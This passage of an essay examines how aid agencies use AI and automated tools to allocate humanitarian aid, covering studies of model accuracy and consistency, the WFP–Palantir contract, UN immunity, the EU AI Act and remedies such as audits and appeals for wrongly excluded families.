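The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid charity, is one example of an agency that uses AI deliberately. It reported "nearly a dozen" AI projects in July 2026 (International Rescue Committee, 2026), and its web page from November, *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*, gives the number as 20. The July list was part of an appeal to technology companies and philanthropists for money, so it presents the projects favourably. *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026), by the charity's head of research, adds some detail.

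| Project | What the AI does | Effect on who gets help |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost, an information service | Helps moderators answer displaced people's questions | Indirect, through information about services |
| aprendIA | Advises teachers through WhatsApp | Little |
| Assistants for refugees in the United States | Answer questions about jobs and public services | Indirect, through information about services |
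| Mpox diagnosis | Helps health workers recognise the disease | May affect who gets treatment |
| Anti-trafficking tools | Help staff identify cases | May affect who gets support |
| Follow the Forecasts | Helps predict climate shocks | May affect where and when aid arrives |
| Vaccination mapping | Looks for children missing from census records and plans routes | May affect which communities get a visit |

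The vaccination project comes closest to allocating a scarce service, because a team might not visit a settlement that the software fails to find. In October, before the pilots in Somalia had begun, Annan predicted that the project would reduce the cost per child by 25% and find 10% to 20% more children.

The 2025 survey report describes two other uses close to decisions about who gets aid. An aid worker in Yemen used AI to create a spreadsheet that removes duplicate entries from a list of recipients, without uploading the list. People ran the spreadsheet, but a bad matching rule could still remove a family from the list because it shared a name with another. In Afghanistan, a local organisation built a model to predict which women were likely to drop out of its skills training, then offered support such as childcare and transport. The organisation says completion rose by 30%, but the report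 describes no comparison group.

Specialised models have been used to decide who receives aid. In Togo, the government paid rural people whom a model had identified as poor from their phone records. The documented uses of general-purpose models are limited to drafting, translation and analysis, but there may well be undocumented cases in which they influence allocation. A programme officer can paste a list of villages into a chatbot and ask which to visit first, and a survey would probably record this as "planning" or "needs assessment".

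### Reading what people say they need

Analysis that misjudges people's needs can also affect how aid is allocated. Vinck and Pham report that language models do reasonably well with needs that people state directly, such as hunger or shelter. The models do less well when fear, stigma or culture shapes what people say, as it often does with discrimination and threats to their safety.

The full test behind this finding is by Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* They wrote outlines for 150 interviews, and a language model turned these into answers from imaginary refugees who had been asked which needs aid had not met in their camp. Two experienced people labelled the main need in each answer. The researchers then had 46 versions of language models do the same task seven times each, and measured agreement with a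 statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Thirty-two of the 46 versions reached 0.80, a common standard for reliable labelling. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.92 and matched the human label 92.6% of the time, while the two people had agreed with each other on 94.7% of the answers. Turning on a model's step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy score by 10 to 15 percentage points, so an agency that turns it off to save money gets less accurate results.

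The mistakes clustered in certain subjects. Marston and colleagues looked closely at 14 of the reliable models. Thirteen had particular trouble with physical safety and 11 with income, compared with six for food and three for medical care. Six models were weak at recognising discrimination and tended to record the service someone had been denied instead. A woman turned away from a clinic because of her ethnicity would then count as needing medical care, and an agency might send medicine to the clinic that refused her.

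A high overall score can hide this kind of error. Suppose 1,000 people describe their main need, which is food for 300 and safety for 100. A model that labels 20 of the safety cases as food and makes no other mistakes is 98% accurate. But it undercounts the people whose main need is safety by a fifth, and a manager may cut the protection budget to match.

Marston and colleagues recommend spot checks for answers labelled as food or medical care, and systematic human review for those labelled as safety, discrimination, income or water. But the 20 mislabelled cases are among the 320 answers labelled as food, so they would get only spot checks. A random check of 32 of these answers would find two of the mislabelled cases on average, which is enough to reveal the problem but would leave about 18 uncorrected.

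KoboToolbox, which ran the test, is a data collection platform that offers this kind of AI labelling, but it published the results for all 46 versions, including the bad ones. A bigger limitation is that the interviews were artificial and all in English. Real ones contain dialects, translation errors and distress that are hard to imitate. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) reports an early test on real interviews, with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and warns that the models' errors could lead to misleading conclusions. Those models are now far out of date, and even the ones Marston and colleagues tested date from April 2026 or earlier. Newer models may be better at recognising indirect needs, but agencies would have to test them on real interviews to know.

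AI systems also make errors when they draft reports. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a system that writes crisis reports with citations. Its answers were relevant 86% of the time. Citation precision and recall were both just above 76%, so nearly a quarter of its citations may have been wrong, and nearly a quarter of the citations it needed may have been missing. Officials who use such a report to allocate money should therefore check the sources behind the most important figures.

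### The same emergency in different languages

Agencies that sort incoming messages by urgency also need a model that gives the same message the same rating in every language. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) machine-translated 100 short descriptions of emergencies into 29 languages and asked Llama 3.2, a small language model, to rate the urgency of each version. It rated a major gas leak "Critical" in English and Indonesian, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic.

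Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude that leading models are not yet suitable for automatic crisis triage, but their test is too limited to show this. Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages and was far behind the leading models of 2026. The machine translation may also have removed some of the urgency from the text before it reached the model. People rated the emergencies more consistently than the model did, but only eight people took part, and none worked in Marathi or Amharic.

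Their translation tests covered 30 languages. Open models were generally better at translating into English than out of it, so an agency could understand people's messages more reliably than it could reply. For Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, the best translation from English scored 17 on a scale where anything below 20 means substantial loss of information. An agency can easily check its own system by entering the same emergency in every language it serves and comparing the ratings.

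### Asking a model to rank people

Language models handle long lists badly, partly because their answers change with the order of the entries. A common alternative is to have the model compare two people at a time and combine the answers into a ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent such rankings are for households seeking homelessness services and for patients in emergency departments.

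A model can contradict itself within a single run. Suppose that it compares five families and puts family 1 ahead of all the others, and family 2 ahead of the remaining three. It then puts family 3 ahead of 4, 4 ahead of 5, and 5 ahead of 3. The last three answers form a loop that no ranking can satisfy. If there is money for three families, the third place depends on how the software happens to break the loop. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, counts such loops:

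ζ = 1 − (loops found ÷ largest possible number of loops)

Five families can produce at most five loops, so ζ here is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

The model may also rank the same families differently the next time. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five families make ten pairs, so if two rankings agree on eight and disagree on two, τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical rankings score 1.

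Pokharel and colleagues found that Llama's answers contradicted each other least within a run, while Qwen's rankings varied least between runs. An agency that checked only one kind of consistency could therefore choose the wrong model for its purpose. A proxy means test passes both checks because the same data always gives the same score.

A model can rank people consistently and still be unfair or inaccurate. One that always put single men last could score perfectly on both measures, and Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a consistent bias. Their data came from homelessness services and hospitals, so the results show what an aid agency should test for, but not how a model would rank refugees.

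### Whether staff follow the advice

None of these surveys and tests measured how often aid workers follow or override a model. Pokharel and colleagues describe how caseworkers in homelessness services already combine their own judgement with standard scores when they rank households. A language model that gives fluent reasons might influence staff more than a score alone does, though this is a guess.

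The IRC tested Signpost's AI assistant over six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Staff scored its answers for safety and for how well they suited the person asking. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, according to Annan. Because almost one answer in four still failed, the IRC kept the most sensitive questions away from the model and had a person review every response. Staff reported working about 70% faster.

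Annan does not report how many bad answers the reviewers caught. At a 23% failure rate, 230 of 1,000 draft answers would fail. Reviewers would let 23 of those through if they caught 90%, and 115 if they caught half. If reviewers save time by reading each answer less carefully, the lower catch rate could become more likely.

An agency can't tell whether staff check a model's recommendations just by counting how often they override it. A caseworker who accepts 95% of the recommendations may have an excellent model or may have stopped checking. The agency could test this by adding 50 deliberately wrong recommendations to a batch of 1,000 and counting how many of these staff correct, before any family is affected. It could also have half of its caseworkers judge each file before they see the model's ranking, and the other half afterwards. If the second group's choices are much closer to the ranking,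 the model is shaping the allocation even though a person signs every decision.

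## Who answers for an allocation informed by an algorithm

A caseworker's signature shows who approved a list, but an excluded family also needs to know where to seek a remedy. Suppose a family of six in a drought district loses its monthly cash because matching software merged its record with that of another family of the same name. A UN agency runs the programme on a supplier's software, a charity hands out the cash, a foreign government pays for it, and the host government keeps the population registry. A good complaints desk could fix the record in an afternoon, but if the desk fails, the family will find it very hard to hold any of the five accountable for the mistake.

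### Following one wrongly excluded family

The family's chances of redress are best if they are citizens and their own government runs the programme. Kemal (2026), in *Data, algorithmic targeting, and artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system that miscalculated welfare overpayments and demanded money people did not owe. A court ruled it unlawful in 2019, and the government had to repay them.

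Kemal studied Pakistan's emergency cash aid after the 2022 floods, which affected about 33 million people. The government extended an existing welfare programme, using its identity database and social registry. Kemal found that the design, the data and the automated selection all contributed to leaving people out. Pakistani families could at least complain to a government they can vote against. Refugees usually cannot vote where they live, and they may be afraid to challenge the authority that issues their papers.

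A charity normally has no immunity, so the family could sue it. But most emergency aid is discretionary, so the family would have to identify a legal duty that the charity broke. If the charity is based in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation may impose one. The regulation covers organisations established in the EU, wherever the people in their databases live, and restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A caseworker's signature may not be enough to avoid this rule, because the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The family would still have to bring its complaint to a European regulator from a drought district.

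The UN agency is much harder to take to court. Section 2 of the convention on UN privileges (United Nations, 1946) gives the organisation immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it. There is good reason for this, since without immunity a government that disliked a famine finding could ask its own judges to seize the agency's trucks. In return, Section 29 obliges the UN to "make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of private-law disputes, as quoted in Justia's *Georges v. United Nations* (2016).

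That case tested whether the UN keeps its immunity when it provides no such settlement. UN peacekeepers had brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed roughly 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by offering them no way to settle their claims. In an opinion by Judge José Cabranes, the appeals court held that the UN's immunity under Section 2 did not depend on its fulfilling its duty under Section 29. It also held that the victims had no standing to argue that the UN had materially breached the convention, according to Midpage's *Georges v. United Nations*.

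Philip Alston, a UN human rights rapporteur, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016), a lawyer's commentary on the ruling, rejects "legally indefensible" because the court had just upheld the position. But it argues that the UN ought to offer the victims some remedy now that its immunity is secure. The UN apologised that December and proposed a $400 million package, but donors never funded most of it. The victims' compensation therefore depended on voluntary contributions, as the family's cash does.

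The family's claim is weaker than the Haitians' was. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the Haitians' claim, which concerned sewage in a river, saying that this would mean reviewing political and policy matters. A decision about who gets scarce aid is much more clearly a political and policy matter.

The donor decided how much money was available. It answers to its own parliament and auditors, who are likely to ask whether anyone stole the money and much less likely to ask about one family's place on a list. A mistake in that placement costs the donor nothing, because another family receives the cash.

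### The supplier's contract: WFP and Palantir

The supplier's software merged the two records, but the supplier's contract is with the agency, and the family may never learn that the company exists. The best-documented contract of this kind is between WFP and Palantir, an American data company whose customers include the US military and immigration enforcement. WFP said in its 2019 announcement that the partnership would make its data easier to use across the organisation, including for cash transfers, supply chains and nutrition.

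The Global Digital Justice Forum's open letter *Drop Palantir* (2026) asks WFP to leave its contract with Palantir. It reports that DOTS, a system built on Palantir's Foundry software, now covers most of WFP's logistics. Neither the letter nor WFP's announcement describes DOTS as choosing households, so it is more likely to affect where food is stocked than which families get ration cards.

According to the letter, WFP renewed the contract for five years in July 2026. *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) reported on 10 August that WFP was still preparing to renew it. Outsiders cannot check the date or the terms because WFP has not published the contract and freedom-of-information laws do not bind the UN.

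Much of what outsiders know about the World Food Programme's partnership with Palantir comes from a leaked audit. The petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme drop Palantir* credits France24 and PassBlue with revealing the audit, which WFP's own inspector general produced in August 2025. The petition quotes it as finding that WFP had not adequately addressed privacy concerns about DOTS since the partnership began and had no "clearly defined exit strategy". A customer's main sanction against a supplier is to leave, so an agency with no exit plan has little power to hold its supplier accountable.

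The two sides also disagree about whether DOTS handles aid recipients' data. Jean-Martin Bauer of WFP told a UN committee that no beneficiary data or personal identifying information passes through it. The letter cites research by the campaign group Tech for Bad, which found that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the applications used with SCOPE, its database of aid recipients, for "data reconciliation".

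Both statements could be true. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the recipients' data as aggregate, and staff don't need to send anyone's name to compare 10,000 payments due with 9,800 made. But aggregates also carry risks. A table showing that 4,000 people collect food at a certain crossroads every Tuesday would be useful to an army even without names. The letter acknowledges no proof of such misuse exists, but argues that WFP's secrecy prevents anyone from looking for it.

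### What the agencies' own rules require

Since courts can rarely hear a case against a UN agency, the family depends on the rules agencies set for themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works mainly in war zones, adopted an AI policy in 2024. On its website, the ICRC summarises the policy's central principle as human control over decisions that affect people's lives, rights and dignity.

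According to *Trying to square the circle* (Devidal, 2024), written by one of the committee's policy advisers, the policy means that staff should use AI only where it makes a tangible difference, and abstain where they have no effective safeguards. They should be able to explain at least when, why and how they use it, and should probably not use a system they cannot explain. The policy also calls for working complaint and remedy processes, and for an alternative for people who cannot or do not want to rely on AI. Our family would benefit from all of this, but Devidal calls the policy "aspirational" and says the committee's own Digital Governance Board oversees compliance.

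UN rules are similar in content and in who enforces them. In 2022 the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI. The principles require human oversight, including the ability to override a system, and generally forbid organisations to hand life-and-death decisions to AI. UN principles on personal data date from 2018, and UNHCR's 2022 data protection policy lets people ask to see and correct their records. WFP has its own data protection rules, and OCHA publishes guidance on handling data responsibly. Each organisation applies these rules to itself, and none of the rules gives an outside body the power to put a family back on an aid list.

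The rules may also fail to cover the tool that caused the mistake. A rule that applies only to "AI" can exclude a spreadsheet formula or a name-matching script, either of which can leave a family without food. Agencies would protect people better if they applied the same duties to any automated step that affects who receives aid.

### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, national authorities can fine organisations that break its rules. The Act classifies as high-risk any AI system that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether people qualify for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell those affected that they are using it. Public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before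 using it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

The EU's AI Act was written for applicants such as a family in a Spanish or Polish welfare office, and it reaches much less of the aid that Europe pays for abroad. The act covers suppliers that sell AI in the EU, users established there, and outsiders whose systems produce results for use in the EU. A UN office in Nairobi that scores refugees in Kenya fits none of these categories and also has immunity. A French charity that scores families in Chad is established in the EU, but it is unclear whether its aid counts as public assistance provided on behalf of an authority.

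Many aid tools would fall outside the act no matter where an agency used them. The act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, which probably describes the sorting in Kakuma. A regression formula fitted to survey data is a less clear case. The benefits clause concerns decisions about individual people, but the INFORM index, which the Commission uses to help divide its own aid, scores whole crises.

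The Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group's *A Framework for the Ethical Use of Advanced Data Science Methods*, written in 2020 by data scientists and aid workers, argues that nobody should use humanitarian work to pilot technology that the law would forbid in countries such as Britain or the United States. The Commission, as a major donor, could apply this idea without changing the act by requiring the agencies it funds to meet the act's duties, including notifying the family, logging the decision and explaining it on request. The family still could not enforce these duties, but the Commission could stop funding an agency that ignored them.

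### OCHA's ranked appeals

A family whose record is correct can also lose its aid because planners have ranked its whole district below the cutoff for aid. The ranked version of OCHA's 2025 appeal, in which country plans started from the areas with the worst severity ratings, covered $29.1 billion of the original $44 billion. OCHA said aid workers were not limiting life-saving help to a "predetermined matrix" (UN News, 2025).

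Plans for refugees and migrants used a different method, which covered people because of their status as well as their needs. It sorted activities into three tiers, with food, shelter, emergency health care and registration in the first. OCHA reports that these plans kept 27.8 million of 35 million people, or 79%. If the two sets of plans do not overlap, the country plans kept 86.6 million of 143.7 million, or 60%. Because the methods differed, two people in equal need could have had different chances of staying in a plan. The percentages alone do not show that refugees were favoured, since their needs may have been worse or their original plans tighter.

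The 2026 appeal included a $23 billion priority tier from the start. Supporters of such rankings hope they will discipline donors, because a government that ignores a public list of the worst crises has to explain itself. Critics fear that a ranking shields donors from blame by making a shortage they caused look like a technical finding about who needs help.

Early funding figures show little sign that the ranking disciplined donors. Donors had given $5.5 billion by 10 June 2025 and, according to OCHA's *Inter-Agency Coordinated Appeals* (2025), $5.96 billion by 30 June, two weeks after OCHA launched the ranked appeal. But two weeks is far too short for a government to change its budget, and nobody knows what donors would have given without the ranking.

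A ranked appeal risks giving donors cover because it makes the same funding look more generous. The $5.96 billion was 13.5% of the full appeal but 20% of the ranked one. Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, anticipated this. In the launch statement OCHA published, he insisted that the original plan "remains fully valid and should be fully funded", but a finance minister can still quote the higher percentage.

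OCHA could count the 31 million people with severe needs who had received nothing partly because it grades severity. A parliament or newspaper could use that number against a donor. But donors do not have to say how their own choices differ from the ranking, and until they do, the ranking will probably protect them more than it embarrasses them.

### The American pledge

The United States had funded 45% of the global appeal before its cuts, according to OCHA, so its conditions can affect who receives aid more than any severity score does. On 29 December 2025 it signed an agreement with OCHA and pledged an initial $2 billion, about 9% of the priority tier for 2026, to funds that OCHA manages. The State Department warned UN agencies to "adapt, shrink or die", and the United States wanted them to reduce overheads and duplication in return for the money.

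The pledge covered 17 countries, including Sudan, Haiti, Ukraine and Bangladesh. It left out Afghanistan and Yemen, where American officials said aid had reached armed groups, and Gaza, for which they planned separate funding. The agreement gave OCHA more say over how to divide the money, but only among countries Washington had approved. A severity ranking can therefore be accurate for the countries on the list without influencing which countries are on it.

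How much such an exclusion matters depends on the other donors. Suppose that a fund has $100 million to divide among countries, and the excluded ones would receive $20 million by need. The fund's manager can pay them only from money that carries no restriction:

| Restricted money | Unrestricted money | Due to the excluded countries by need | Most they can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
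| $80 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $90 million | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |

In the first two rows, the manager can offset the restriction by giving the excluded countries more of the other donors' money. In the third, the donor's veto determines the result. A global fund such as CERF can shift money this way, but a single-country fund cannot. The other donors may also refuse, since they would be paying for Yemen in place of the United States.

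There is a reasonable argument for letting donors set such conditions. The money belongs to their taxpayers, and a government that believes an armed group is stealing food has grounds to stop sending it. A fund that refused all conditional money might be smaller, which would hurt people in Sudan without helping anyone in Yemen. But if the fund accepts these conditions, it should report that a donor excluded Yemen and the reason the donor gave, so that nobody mistakes Yemen's small allocation for a sign of low need.

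### Publishing criteria and political overrides

Publishing the criteria is the cheapest of the proposed remedies. A family that knows the rules can see that the agency has counted a goat the family no longer owns. Families can also use published criteria to game the system, but an agency that fears this can show each family its own entries while keeping the weights private. Seeing those entries would have been enough for the family in our example, who would have noticed a stranger's children on their record. It does little for a family whose entries are all correct and whose problem is the rule itself.

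Criteria also don't show when an official set them aside, so the agency could keep a written record of overrides. An entry might record that a district ranked third for severity but received no money because the host government had refused a permit, along with who accepted the refusal and when. OCHA already publishes the results of its 2025 ranking on a dashboard that users can sort by operation, type of aid and severity. Adding the reason for each exception would take little extra work, since local leaders had to argue for those exceptions anyway.

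The obvious way to evade such a record is to change the severity rating itself, so that no override appears. An agency could make this harder by finalizing and dating the ratings before anyone discusses money. It would also need to withhold some entries, such as those that would reveal a convoy's route, until a set release date.

### Audits that nobody has to obey

WFP's auditors have repeatedly found similar privacy problems. In February 2020 they reported that WFP had no programme for managing the privacy and security risks of outside suppliers, and no consistent approach to data protection in contracts. An August 2023 review of partner organisations found that WFP needed to add data privacy to its checks on them. Two years later, the leaked audit of DOTS found that privacy concerns remained unaddressed. This pattern suggests that the auditors were competent but that their findings had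 too little effect.

Auditors can also examine how households are selected. WFP's *Audit reports* lists an April 2026 audit of its work in Chad that covered targeting, identity management and channels for community feedback. But these auditors work for WFP and report within it. An outside auditor would be more independent, especially if the agency could not choose which findings to publish. The findings would still need consequences, such as a rule that the agency may not renew a contract while a high-priority finding remains open. WFP's executive board, made up of member states, could adopt that rule, although some of its members are donors whose own conditions an honest auditor might criticise.

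Auditors also need records of what went wrong. The Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group found that people were generally reluctant to report harmful incidents involving data, and that the incidents they did report were poorly tracked. OCHA's data centre has developed a peer review process for predictive models, which can catch a bad assumption before anyone relies on it. But a reviewer reading code would not discover that two families in one village share a name. To find that problem, someone has to record a family's complaint and pass it to the people who maintain the software.

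### An appeal that can change the result

Vinck and Pham argue that human review can protect people only if reviewers have the authority to intervene, understand the system's limits and the local context, and can see records of the system's inputs and outputs. People must also have a way to appeal that they can actually use. Vinck and Pham would not let an agency use AI to help determine who gets aid until these arrangements exist.

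The merged record shows why each condition matters. A hotline worker without authority can only log the call, and one who trusts the software will tell the family that it has already been paid. A reviewer who sees only the final list cannot tell that two records became one, and people without a smartphone cannot use an appeal process that requires one. Vinck and Pham mention a cash programme in northeast Nigeria in which digital systems deepened exclusion, but they do not test whether their conditions would have prevented it. Their case rests mainly on reasoning, which is persuasive for household lists.

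The strongest objection is that delay and expense also cause deaths. Suppose that a population of 100,000 has a famine-level death rate of two per 10,000 a day, or 20 deaths a day, and that aid would prevent half of them. Delaying the first payment for two weeks while families appeal would lead to about 140 more deaths. A $50,000 appeals office would also use money that could feed 2,500 people for a month, at $20 each.

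The figure of 140 applies only if the agency hears appeals before it pays. Vinck and Pham require an appeal to be available, but not that everyone wait for it. When aid is new, an agency can pay the first list at once and keep a reserve for families who win later. When it is taking away aid that people already depend on, it should decide appeals first, so that people keep their aid while they wait. UNHCR and WFP advised this before the Kakuma cuts and then failed to do it. If 1,000 families of five each keep their $100 monthly payment for one extra month while they appeal, the agency needs $100,000, some of which will go to families who lose.

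Whether the $50,000 office is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes it corrects. With a fixed budget, a successful appeal may not feed more people, since it moves a ration from a less needy family to a needier one. If the office corrects mistakes for 2,000 families of five, it costs $5 a person, a quarter of one month's ration. If it corrects mistakes for only 50 families, it costs $200 a person, and the agency would do better to buy food and check a random sample of records.

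Appeals suit decisions about named families, but they do not work when a forecast misses a whole district, because nobody there receives a refusal to appeal against. A local health officer or farmers' association would instead need the right to request a new assessment, and somebody would have to pay for the survey it requires.

### Who should hold the data

Vinck and Pham also want local organisations and affected people to have real authority over decisions about data, including who may reuse it and which system to buy. People from the district would probably have known that two families shared a name, and they would be easier for the family to find than a privacy officer in Rome.

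"Local" control, though, can mean control by the government of Bangladesh, which passed Rohingya refugees' details to Myanmar, or by the Houthi authorities, who fought WFP over fingerprints. It can also mean control by a village committee, which may leak a list to the militia that its members fear. Keeping the data with an international agency does not make it safe either. A cyberattack on WFP in May 2026, condemned in Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), exposed the personal data of 600,000 households in Gaza.

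Technical safeguards protect data less than agencies tend to suggest. Encryption protects stored data, but Vinck and Pham point out that an AI model has to work on readable data, so sensitive details may be exposed while it runs. Removing names offers only partial protection, because someone can still identify people by combining the records with another dataset.

Local organisations also need money to run their own systems. Coppi concludes that aid organisations take the least risk when they build their own software on open-source code with trusted outside help, but that most cannot afford to do so in the short to medium term. The UN's computing centre has begun to offer UN agencies shared hosting and a place to test AI safely. A donor could fund a similar service for local charities, which would cost less than each building its own.

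Collecting less data would reduce the harm from theft, misuse or a government's demands, whoever holds it. Vinck and Pham want enforceable legal duties to limit collection and delete old records. A cash programme may need to know a family's size and how to pay them, but it has no obvious need to keep a thumbprint for five years. The agency should still keep records until the time for appeals has passed, because our family cannot prove that the software merged two records if one of them no longer exists.
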